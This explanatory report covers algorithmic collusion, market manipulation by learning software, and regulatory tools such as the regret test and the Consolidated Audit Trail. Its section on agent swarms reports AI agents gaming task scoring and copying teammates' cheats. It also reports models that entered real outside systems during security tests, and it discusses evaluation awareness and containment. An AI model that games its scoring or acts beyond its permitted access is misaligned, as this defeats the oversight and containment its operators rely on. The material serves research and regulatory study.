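### Objections to reading the simulations as forecasts

The Q-learning programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting. The Danish electronics retailer that changed its prices up to 12 times a day would take 194 years to complete that many rounds. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, and that they had deliberately chosen programs that learn slowly. A firm could also train its software in a simulation first, but the software would then have learned to respond to simulated rivals, which may not behave like the real ones.

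Language models largely avoid this objection because they are already trained when companies start using them. Companies have also begun to use them for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

The complaint that the markets are too simple is harder to answer. Most of the experiments have two sellers with fixed costs, and no new competitors enter. A real shop may face dozens of rivals, some with human managers, and may not see their prices immediately. According to the published abstract of the 2020 study, its findings hold with more firms, unequal costs and some kinds of uncertainty. This makes the result more robust, but the simulated market is still unrealistic.

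*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) raises a third objection, that high prices may be an artefact of the learning method. A basic Q-learning program may stay at a high price only because it has not tried lower ones recently, so its estimates for them are out of date. When the economists let the program also work out what other prices would have earned, it priced much more competitively.

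Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the programs in the earlier studies tried other prices at random, while those of Asker and colleagues did so mechanically, and that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. The forced price cuts support this reply, at least for the 2020 experiment. If the programs had merely overlooked a profitable price cut, forcing one to make the cut should have raised its profit, but it almost never did.

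The dispute matters less to auditors than to theorists, because customers pay too much whichever mechanism keeps prices up. The remedy might differ, though, since a firm can fix a poor learning method, whereas software that punishes price cuts is doing what maximises its profit.

In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues themselves called algorithmic collusion "a real risk" whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

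### Evidence from German petrol stations

Economists can check the simulations against real prices in Germany's petrol market. Stations there must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software that can learn became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024) used these records to compare stations before and after they adopted such software.

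The researchers could not see which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. If several of these changed at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. A station might adopt software because its local market was changing, which would affect its margins anyway. To reduce this problem, they used adoption across the station's brand to predict whether it would adopt.

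Margins rose at competing stations but not at isolated ones, as one would expect from the simulations. If the software had only been better at judging demand, margins at isolated stations should have risen too. The delay of about a year before margins rose is also consistent with the programs having to learn.

But other explanations remain. Fixed-rule software that matches every price cut could keep prices high without learning anything. Rival stations may also have bought the same product, in which case the supplier's design could explain the result. The researchers had no access to the programs and could not make one cut its price to see how a rival's would respond. Collusion is also unusually easy in petrol, because every station sells nearly the same thing and can see its rivals' prices immediately. The margins are averages over many stations, so the study does not identify any station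 that broke the law.

Fish and colleagues mention a broader study by Adams and colleagues (2026), which found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This finding is weaker evidence of collusion, because better pricing can raise a firm's mark-up without help from its rivals.

### Simulated trading

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), University of Michigan researchers Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied manipulation by simulating a market whose trades determined a published reference price. One trader also held contracts outside the market that gained value when this price moved in a particular direction. It learned by trial and error, with its total profit as the reward.

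The trader learned to make trades that lost money in the market but moved the reference price. For example, it might overpay by $10 for some shares, raise the reference price by one cent, and gain $50 on 5,000 outside contracts. Nobody had programmed this tactic, but the reward made it profitable. A firm that trains software on total profit should therefore expect it to find manipulative trades unless the training or the controls prevent them.

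*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same university, simulated traders who learned about prices from other traders' orders. These traders made the market work better when everyone was honest, but they also made it vulnerable to spoofing. Testing them without a spoofer would have shown only the benefit.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) studies speculators who have private information about an asset's value. When they compete, they trade heavily on the information, and the price soon reflects it. If they all trade more cautiously, they can share a larger profit. Q-learning programs learned to do this without communicating.

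They did so in two ways. In some markets, a program treated an unusual price as a sign that a rival had traded too aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively itself. In others, a few unlucky losses led the programs to stop trading aggressively for good, which the economists call "artificial stupidity". This second behaviour resembles the artefact that critics found in the pricing experiments, but it too harms other investors, because it makes prices less informative.

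Fish and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, cited this kind of evidence when warning that AI programs might cooperate at other investors' expense. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, raised a related concern in April 2025. It warned that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*.

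Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, said in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much), as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he had warned that such agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading.

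In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says that the risks could grow rapidly and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. By November, the Bank was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

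### Project Logos

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The banks want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time. They will also look for conditions that make the models' decisions more alike.

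Market swings are larger when managers make similar trades. Suppose 50 managers each buy or sell an amount that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of €1 million. If their decisions are unrelated, many of their trades cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of √50 × €1 million, or about €7 million. If the correlation between any two managers is 0.5, the figure is √(50 × (1 + 49 × 0.5)) × €1 million, or about €36 million. The market then has to absorb swings about five times as large, even though each manager's own trades vary no more than before.

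The project's poster also lists amplification under stress and possible interventions among its tasks, with a proof of concept and a report as planned outputs. The BIS project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, listed the project as ongoing and gave no results, so Logos is not yet evidence on whether language models herd. Any results will concern portfolio managers and may not apply to software that trades thousands of times a second.

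### What regulators can and cannot learn from a simulation

So far, regulators have mainly used simulations to learn what to look for. Before 2020, an official could doubt that simple software would learn to punish a price cut without instructions. The experiments showed that it can, and researchers then looked for the consequences in a real market in the petrol-station study. Designers have also learned from simulations to watch for the effects of a sentence in a prompt or a reward based on total profit.

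*Institutional AI* (2026), which tests a remedy for collusion between language models in a simulated market, describes research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. An authority that looked only for collusion between competing sellers would miss this.

Regulators can also use a simulation to test a rule before imposing it. For instance, they could limit how often the simulated sellers change their prices, then run the market again. But the result is reliable only if the simulated sellers adapt to the rule as real ones would.

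No simulation described here is enough to judge a particular firm. To do that, an authority would have to obtain the actual software and settings of the firm and its rivals, run the programs together itself, and build a convincing model of the customers. The firms' lawyers would then dispute its assumptions about demand. In the two-firm market above, raising the production cost from $2 to $3.50 would raise the competitive price from $6 to $7, so an authority that underestimated the cost could mistake competing firms for a cartel.

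Calculating that benchmark requires a lot of information that an authority may not have. The regret test is an alternative that uses a seller's own price records and is meant to require less of that information.

### Cheating that spreads, and simulations that leak

AI agents that do ordinary office work can also affect one another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that could cheat by exploiting how a task was scored. The experiments were planned in detail before any data was collected, and they used six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

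Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An auditor who tested these agents one at a time would have approved most of them.

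This is the strongest evidence that the argument for simulating markets also applies to AI agents. But it concerns artificial tasks and does not measure how often one company's agent would see another's cheating in practice. When two agents negotiate over a delivery, they exchange messages but may never see how each other's employers score their work.

Capable agents can also enter real systems during a simulation, a risk that does not arise when simulating two pricing programs. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that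 their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a similar incident, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed others.

Trading firms have had a milder version of this problem. In 2011, for example, Knight Capital's test data leaked into live trading. In the AI incidents, the test itself reached the outside world, and being told that nothing was real probably made the models less careful.

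### The case for simulating AI agents together

A regulator who wanted to run agents from several companies in one artificial market would have to defend five claims.

1. Some harms appear only when agents interact. Vaid's experiments support this, and so do the pricing studies. The objection is that many failures need only one agent, which can leak a document or delete a file by itself. For those, a simulated market adds cost and complication to a simpler test.

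2. The simulated agents are close enough to the real ones. Here AI agents have an advantage over trading software, because a regulator can often run the same commercial model that companies use. But the pricing experiments also showed that a sentence in the instructions can change the outcome. The regulator would therefore need the companies' actual prompts and tools, and would have to repeat the simulation when a new model replaced the old one.

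3. There is a benchmark for the result. A competitive price serves for sellers, but nobody has an equivalent for agents that arrange deliveries or answer complaints. The regulator could instead compare how often agents break a rule when alone and when together, as Vaid did. That comparison detects the effect of interaction, provided that someone has first written down which actions count as breaking the rule.

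4. Agents behave in the simulation as they would outside it. Evaluation awareness counts against this, since a model that recognises an artificial market may behave better there. The 2026 incidents point to the opposite error, in which a model treats real surroundings as artificial and behaves worse. A regulator can run the same market with and without signs that it is a test, and treat a large difference as a reason to distrust the result.

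5. The simulation can be kept apart from the real world. Telling an agent that its surroundings are simulated does nothing to contain it, so the separation has to come from the network: no route to the internet, no working passwords and no real money. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the containment. The objection is that a sealed market is also a less realistic one, because agents cannot visit live websites or deal with real customers. For agents capable of breaking into other systems, a regulator would have to accept that loss of realism. For weaker ones, such as a model that can only return a price, the danger is small and a cheap simulation of the kind Neves and Bussmann ran is enough.

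## A statistical test for collusion in price records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test for collusion that needs much less information than simulating a market. The regulator uses one seller's record of its prices and sales to estimate whether other prices would have earned it more. The regulator doesn't read the seller's code, look for an agreement or collect its rivals' records.

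A competing seller cuts its price whenever a cut would raise its profit, given what its rivals charge, but a colluding seller passes up that profit because high prices last only if nobody undercuts them. The test relies on this difference.

### Regret and calibrated regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit per round that it would have made by charging the best single price throughout. Its calibrated regret is the extra profit it would have made by replacing each price it used, whenever it used it, with the best alternative:

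calibrated regret = max over σ of (1 ÷ T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and xₜ(p) is the number of items it would have sold in that round at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Each item costs the seller c, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have made in round t at price p. The symbol σ stands for a rule for replacing prices, such as "€7 whenever the price was €8". A rule can change each price differently or leave it unchanged. The formula gives the largest average gain per round that any rule would have produced.

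The two shops from the discussion of source code each pay €2 for an item and charge €7 or €8. They share two customers a day unless one shop is cheaper, in which case it gets both. The table compares the ten-day records of a shop that competes and a shop that holds a high price.

| | Shop that competes | Shop that holds €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price | €7 every day | €8 every day |
| Shop's own price | €8 on day 1, then €7 | €8 every day |
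| Profit over ten days | 9 × €5 = €45 | 10 × €6 = €60 |
| Profit if it had replaced €8 with €7 | 10 × €5 = €50 | 10 × €10 = €100 |
| Calibrated regret per day | (50 − 45) ÷ 10 = €0.50 | (100 − 60) ÷ 10 = €4 |

The competing shop's regret comes entirely from its mistake on the first day. If it charges €7 for another 90 days, its regret falls to 5 ÷ 100, or €0.05 a day. The other shop's regret stays at €4 as long as both shops hold their price. Hartline and colleagues therefore treat a seller as competitive if its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

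The calculation keeps the rival's prices fixed. In reality, a rival that lost both its customers would probably have cut its price the next day, so the second shop would not have earned €100. Hartline and colleagues leave this reaction out on purpose, because a shop that stays at €8 only because it expects retaliation is colluding in the economists' sense.

With two prices, a seller that has calibrated regret always has ordinary regret too, but with three it can have calibrated regret alone. Suppose customers will pay no more than €4 on five of the ten days, and one shop knows which days. Its rival charges €8 throughout. On the five poor days, the shop charges €4, sells two items and earns €4 a day. On the other five, it matches its rival's €8 and earns €6 a day, for a total of €50 over the ten days. Charging €7 every day would also have earned €50, and any other single price would have earned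 less, so the shop has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged €7 only on the days when it charged €8, it would have earned €20 more, so its calibrated regret is €2 a day.

Calibrated regret also allows for innocent reasons why prices move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. If each hotel's weekday price is its best response to that demand, each hotel's regret is zero.

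### Estimating sales that never happened

In these examples, we know how many items would have sold at each price, but a real record contains only the sales at the price the shop charged. If the shop charged €8 and sold one item, the regulator still has to find out how many it would have sold at €7.

Random prices make this possible. Suppose a shop picks its price at random each morning, charging €8 with 90 per cent probability and €7 with 10 per cent. Over 100 days, it charges €7 about ten times and sells two items each time. For each of those days, the regulator divides sales by the probability of the price, which gives 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. The other days count as zero. With exactly ten €7 days, the regulator estimates average sales at €7 as 10 × 20 ÷ 100 = 2 items a day. This method is right on average because chance, not demand, determined when the shop charged €7. The shop has to record the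 probabilities as well as its prices and sales.

The regulator may not know the shop's costs either, so it sets a range of possible costs, calculates the regret for each one, and uses the lowest figure, called the plausible regret. For the shop that kept its price at €8, the regret at a cost of c is 2 × (7 − c) − (8 − c), or 6 − c. If the regulator knows that the cost is between €1.50 and €2.50, the plausible regret is €3.50 a day, which is still high.

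The regulator chooses a target level of regret, r. It adds a margin of error to the seller's estimated plausible regret and passes the seller if the sum is no more than 2r. Given enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will pass with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A seller whose plausible regret is 2r or more will fail with the same probability. Sellers in between may pass or fail. The margin is wide when a seller has experimented little, so a seller that provides too little evidence fails.

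Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × M ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

The seller chooses among k prices, gives each a probability of at least π in every round, and can take in at most M per round. The accepted chance of error is α. For the two shops, k is 2 and M is €16. With a target of €1 a day, a π of 10 per cent and an α of 5 per cent, the regulator needs about 1.26 million days of data, or more than 3,400 years.

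That number is enough for any market, even in the worst case, so a smaller one might be enough for a real regulator. But the requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of prices, and most shops offer more than two. An online advertising exchange might hold a million auctions in a day, but a corner shop will never produce a record that long.

### Pessimistic regret and unknown costs

The original test required a seller to have some chance of choosing each price on the list in every round. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), Hartline, Wang and Zhang point out that some competitive sellers would fail for that reason alone. For example, a shop may always charge €2.99 and never €3.00, or may avoid prices it knows would lose money.

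They solve this by measuring pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the record. For a price the seller never tried, the regulator assumes the seller would have sold as many items as at the next lower price it did try. It could not have sold more, because raising a price does not attract customers. If the seller tried no lower price, the regulator assumes that every customer would have bought.

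This assumption makes little difference to a shop that skips €3.00, since it adds at most a cent to the shop's regret for each item sold at €2.99. The regulator still calculates a regret of €4 a day for a shop that never charges less than €8, because it assumes that both customers would have bought from the shop at €7.

The refined test therefore admits algorithms that leave out some prices, provided that those prices could not have added much profit. It can also admit some sellers that never recorded their probabilities. If a seller's software changes slowly, the regulator can estimate those probabilities from how often each price appeared over a period.

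The test can miss collusion when the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs. In the same paper, Hartline and colleagues ran two simple Q-learning sellers against each other for a million rounds, 100 times. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20, and no customer would pay more than 1. Competition would have led to prices of at most 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A regulator that failed sellers with regret above 0.006 would have caught this seller if it had known the cost, but would have passed it if it had considered a cost of 0.30 possible.

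The programs in this experiment used the true costs and happened to reach prices that would have been competitive for a firm with higher costs. The shop that held its price at €8 can pass the test in the same way. If the regulator believes the item might cost as much as €6, the shop's plausible regret is 6 − 6 = 0.

A seller could also exploit this gap deliberately by entering an inflated cost in its software. Hartline and colleagues accepted in 2024 that their test would miss such a seller, but argued that regulators already face this problem when people set the prices. In 2025 they proposed that failing the test should be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is in the United States, but that the authority should first investigate which costs are reasonable in that market. They also suggested requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. These measures are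 sensible, but they reduce the test's main advantage, which was how little the regulator needed to know.

### Whether high regret should count as guilt

A seller can have high regret without colluding. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," the computer scientist Aaron Roth says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), adding that this has not been illegal in the past. Software can make such mistakes systematically. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best. Their prices can rise above the competitive level even though no seller threatens or punishes another.

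Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm that wants to make money has no reason to use a bad one. It is fair to expect a company that sells pricing software to thousands of shops to use a good algorithm, but harsher to expect it of a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the result more cautiously. A seller that leads its rivals to a high price and one that charges it out of ignorance may look identical, and he calls both "non-competitive" without deciding whether either has colluded.

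A seller can even fail the test by charging too little, because the formula treats a price that is too low in the same way as one that is too high. If one of the two shops closes for ten days and the other keeps its price at €7, although both customers would have paid €8, the open shop's regret is 2 × €6 − 2 × €5 = €2 a day, enough to fail at the target of €1.

The duty to randomise is another burden. A competing shop that charges €8 on one day in ten, only to produce data, loses €5 each time, or €0.50 a day on average. With ten prices and a minimum probability of 1 per cent each, a tenth of all customers would face a random price, and some would resent it. Lower probabilities reduce the cost to the seller but weaken the evidence. If the shops' minimum probability fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the regulator would need 3.6 times as much data. The 2025 refinement doesn't remove the duty entirely,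 since a seller that never tries a lower price gets the pessimistic estimate.

### Pairs of sellers that keep prices high

One objection is that prices can be high even when a seller would pass the test. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) pairs a seller whose software keeps its calibrated regret low with a rival that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution weighted towards high prices. Since the rival is usually expensive, the first seller does best by charging a high price too, and the rival profits when it happens to be cheaper. In numerical calculations, the resulting prices were at least about 74 per cent of what a monopolist would charge.

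The rival cannot threaten the other seller, because it ignores what that seller does. With suitable probabilities, neither seller could earn more by switching algorithms, so the high prices would persist. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator would find it very hard to object to such prices.

Hartline and colleagues answer that the seller with the lottery has high calibrated regret, so an audit of both sellers would catch it. Nisan and Zerah (2026) support this answer in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. They prove that if both sellers minimise calibrated regret, prices end up close to the competitive level in the standard market that economists use for pricing experiments. The result does not apply to Q-learning programs, because they give up profit today for profit later.

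Low ordinary regret would not be enough. Nisan and Zerah show that two sellers can both achieve it and still reach very high prices. Hartline and colleagues show that one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into charging too much while both sellers keep their ordinary regret close to zero. A regulator that used this simpler measure could therefore pass two sellers who overcharge their customers.

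So the test works best if the regulator can apply it to every seller in the market, including those that set prices by hand. But partial compliance may also help. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan analyse a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer and costs are zero. If one typical seller out of ten switches to a strategy with low ordinary regret, the average market price falls to at most (ln 10 + 1) ÷ 10, or 33 per cent of the maximum. If five sellers switch, it falls to at most 9 per cent. However, if the remaining algorithms can recognise a single defector and adapt to it, prices may stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

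### A proposal that lawmakers have not followed

In 2025 California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms, and senators introduced a bill in the US Congress. None of these measures uses the regret test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe them as attempts to ban certain algorithms or stop algorithms from communicating, even indirectly.

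Hartline and colleagues argue that a complete ban on indirect communication would be a mistake. When learning algorithms respond to a market, their choices come to depend on one another, and each can profit from the information in that pattern. They prove that, in some games, a wide class of algorithms cannot keep calibrated regret low without producing such information. A law against all of it would therefore also forbid some algorithms that compete properly.

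This is a good argument against a blanket ban but not against narrower rules. The proof uses games built to make the problem appear, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be typical. The proof doesn't show that competing shops need to see each other's confidential data, and they favour closer scrutiny of suppliers that combine such data. They describe statistical tests, together with legal protection for algorithms that pass them, as "a possible avenue". As of July 2026, the test was still a proposal, with results from theory and simulation but none from a real investigation.

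### Agents that bid, buy or do office work

The test is well suited to AI agents that bid in auctions. Suppose two companies' agents compete for advertising slots, each worth €2 to either company. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In each auction, one agent bids 20 cents and the other bids 10 cents, and they swap bids for the next auction. Over ten auctions, each agent wins five times and earns 5 × €1.80 = €9. If one of them had bid 30 cents whenever it bid 10, it would have won the other five auctions and earned another 5 × €1.70 = €8.50. Its calibrated regret is therefore €8.50 / 10 = €0.85 per auction.

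The platform that runs the auctions knows all the bids, so it can calculate the result of any alternative bid without asking anyone to randomise. It may not know what a slot is worth to each company, but Hartline describes an established method of inferring a bidder's value from its bids, which works much like plausible regret. However, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that regret audits of one bidder's record at a time can miss coordination between bidding agents built on language models, so an auditor should also compare the bidders' records with one another.

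The test can also work for a purchasing agent. Suppose an agent orders the same box of paper every week for €52 from a supplier that pays to be promoted, while another supplier offers it for €50. The agent's regret is €2 per order. This suggests that the agent favours the promoted supplier or hasn't compared prices, and either would interest the company paying for the paper. It isn't evidence of collusion between sellers.

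By contrast, when an agent answers complaints, rearranges meetings and edits contracts, no definite sum of money depends on each email, and nobody can list all the replies the agent might have sent. A replacement rule specifies what the agent should have done every time it made a certain choice, so if the agent sent each reply only once, the rule also has no repeated choices to replace.

An auditor who wants to use regret to judge an agent therefore has to establish four things.

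1. The result of each choice can be expressed as a single number. Profit serves for bidding, and price serves for purchasing if the goods and delivery terms are the same. For office work, a company could have people or another model grade every action. The auditor would then be measuring how well the agent pleases the graders, who may overlook a confident mistake.

2. The agent makes the same kind of choice many times. Bidding agents do, but the company may replace the underlying model halfway through the record. Calibrated regret describes what happened in a particular period, not the software in general. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive program, and passes if the coin happens to select the competitive one. A good record from last month is thus weak evidence about a model installed this morning.

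3. The auditor can find out what the alternatives would have brought. Auction records and posted prices provide this directly. Otherwise the agent has to experiment at random, which is tolerable when it means charging €7 instead of €8. No company would let an agent delete files or send contracts at random so that an auditor could learn what happens.

4. Low regret is what the auditor wants to see. When sellers compete, it usually is, because customers benefit. But a purchasing agent that lies to a supplier to get a discount may have very low regret, so the auditor would need other evidence of how it got the price. On the other hand, evaluation awareness is much less of a problem than in an ordered test, because the record comes from real transactions. An agent that knew about the audit could pass by bidding competitively all the time, which is what the regulator wants it to do.

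## Keeping records from which events can be reconstructed

The regret test needs one seller's record of prices and sales. To explain a market crash or prove manipulation, a regulator needs much more detailed records from many firms, and the firms must have started keeping them before anyone knew they would matter.

### What the records have to contain

Suppose a share's price falls by 8 per cent in one second, and an investigator suspects that a particular fund's program started the fall. A list of completed trades may not show whether it did, because the program could have pushed the price down with orders that it then cancelled. The investigator therefore needs a record of every order, change and cancellation. Each entry has to identify the firm and, ideally, the algorithm or person that made the decision. If an order passed through several brokers, the investigator must be able to connect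 their entries. The firms must also keep these records long enough for an investigation that may happen years later.

Their clocks also have to agree. Suppose fund A's log has a sale at 10 milliseconds past ten o'clock, and fund B's log has one at 70 milliseconds past. If each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, A may have sold at 60 and B at 20, so B may have sold first. An investigator can be sure of the sequence only if the two timestamps are more than 100 milliseconds apart. A high-frequency program can react in one millisecond, so a long chain of reactions can happen within 100 milliseconds.

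### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US fund manager, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The firm's algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule could speed up the selling even when nobody new wanted to buy. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, it would try to sell 1,800. An investigator could see from a record of orders that the sales accelerated, but would need the algorithm's settings to learn why.

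At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The disruption in ordinary shares was just starting. Better Markets (2026) says that some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000, and that the market temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value.

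The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash and their findings on 1 October, almost five months after it (Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). They had plenty of data. The preliminary report drew on trades in more than 19 billion shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to the SEC, quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

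But the best quotes leave out the orders waiting at other prices. Without those, investigators cannot tell how many buyers were waiting just below the market price, or when they withdrew. The SEC admitted in 2012 that it could not "accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" the lists of unfilled orders for shares, in a passage quoted by FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Futures trading was easier to reconstruct because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, whose records identified the accounts.

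The official report blamed a combination of causes, and CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). The big sale came when traders were nervous and there were few buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases were only about 200. Other traders spread the fall to shares, where many firms' systems stopped trading.

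### Disputes over the official account

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the futures exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash of 6 May 2010. They had traded in the same way that day as on the three previous days. Many people had already blamed them, and the study cites a survey from that June in which over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as primary contributors. The finding is good evidence about futures, but it doesn't cover shares, where the records were worst.

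Waddell & Reed replied that its trades were only 1 per cent of the day's volume (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). CME, the futures exchange operator, defended them as genuine hedging. A share of the day's volume is a poor measure because traders who pass contracts back and forth inflate the total. FOW's net figures are more useful. By 2:45, investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts net, including some 35,000 from the fund, while investors increasing theirs had bought about 50,000. Without the fund, sales would have been smaller than purchases, although some of those buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen.

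The timing of the sales gives the fund's defenders a better argument. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 and sold more than half of the contracts after the pause, while prices were rising.

The official report also did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. For more than two hours that day, Sarao kept large sell orders in the E-mini market that he did not intend to have filled, and he cancelled them about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. US authorities charged him in 2015, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. People still dispute whether his orders helped cause the crash. Even a complete record is of little use until someone searches it for the right thing. The exchange had a record of Sarao's orders all along, but the authorities pursued him only after another trader spotted the pattern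 in market data and alerted the CFTC.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in US shares and options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the CAT links orders in a "daisy chain". For example, a broker might number a customer's order A17 and send it to a second broker, which numbers it B52 and sends it to an exchange, which numbers it X90. The second broker's report connects A17 to B52, and the exchange's report connects B52 to X90. The database then gives all three entries the same identifier.

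Each of the older American sources lacks something an investigator may need. "Blue sheets" are records of completed trades that brokers supply on request.

| Source | Cancelled orders | An order's path between firms | The customer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | No | No | Yes |
| Exchanges' data feeds | Only orders shown to the market | No | No |
| CAT, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, only a code |

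An investigator using blue sheets alone could not detect spoofing, because the deceptive orders never become trades.

The CAT took 12 years to finish. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan only in 2016. In May 2020 the SEC set deadlines with financial penalties because it was frustrated with the exchanges' slow progress, according to SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

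The audit trail also cost far more than the SEC had expected. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that building it cost more than $500 million. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than expected. The estimate in the 2016 plan was about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion.

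Figures in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) imply that the cost of cloud computing fell from about $1.25 per million events in 2022 to 88 cents in 2024. The total bill hardly changed, because the number of events rose by 41 per cent. The SEC has since cut costs by relaxing some requirements. The database's operator now has to produce an early version of the links only when the SEC asks for it. It completes the final version on the fifth day after a trade, once firms have corrected their errors. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the operator can also delete data sooner.

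Privacy was the other main objection. The original plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to hackers and warrantless government surveillance (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020 and the remaining personal details by January 2026. Officials can still follow one anonymous customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This is a sensible compromise, since officials need the name only after they find something suspicious.

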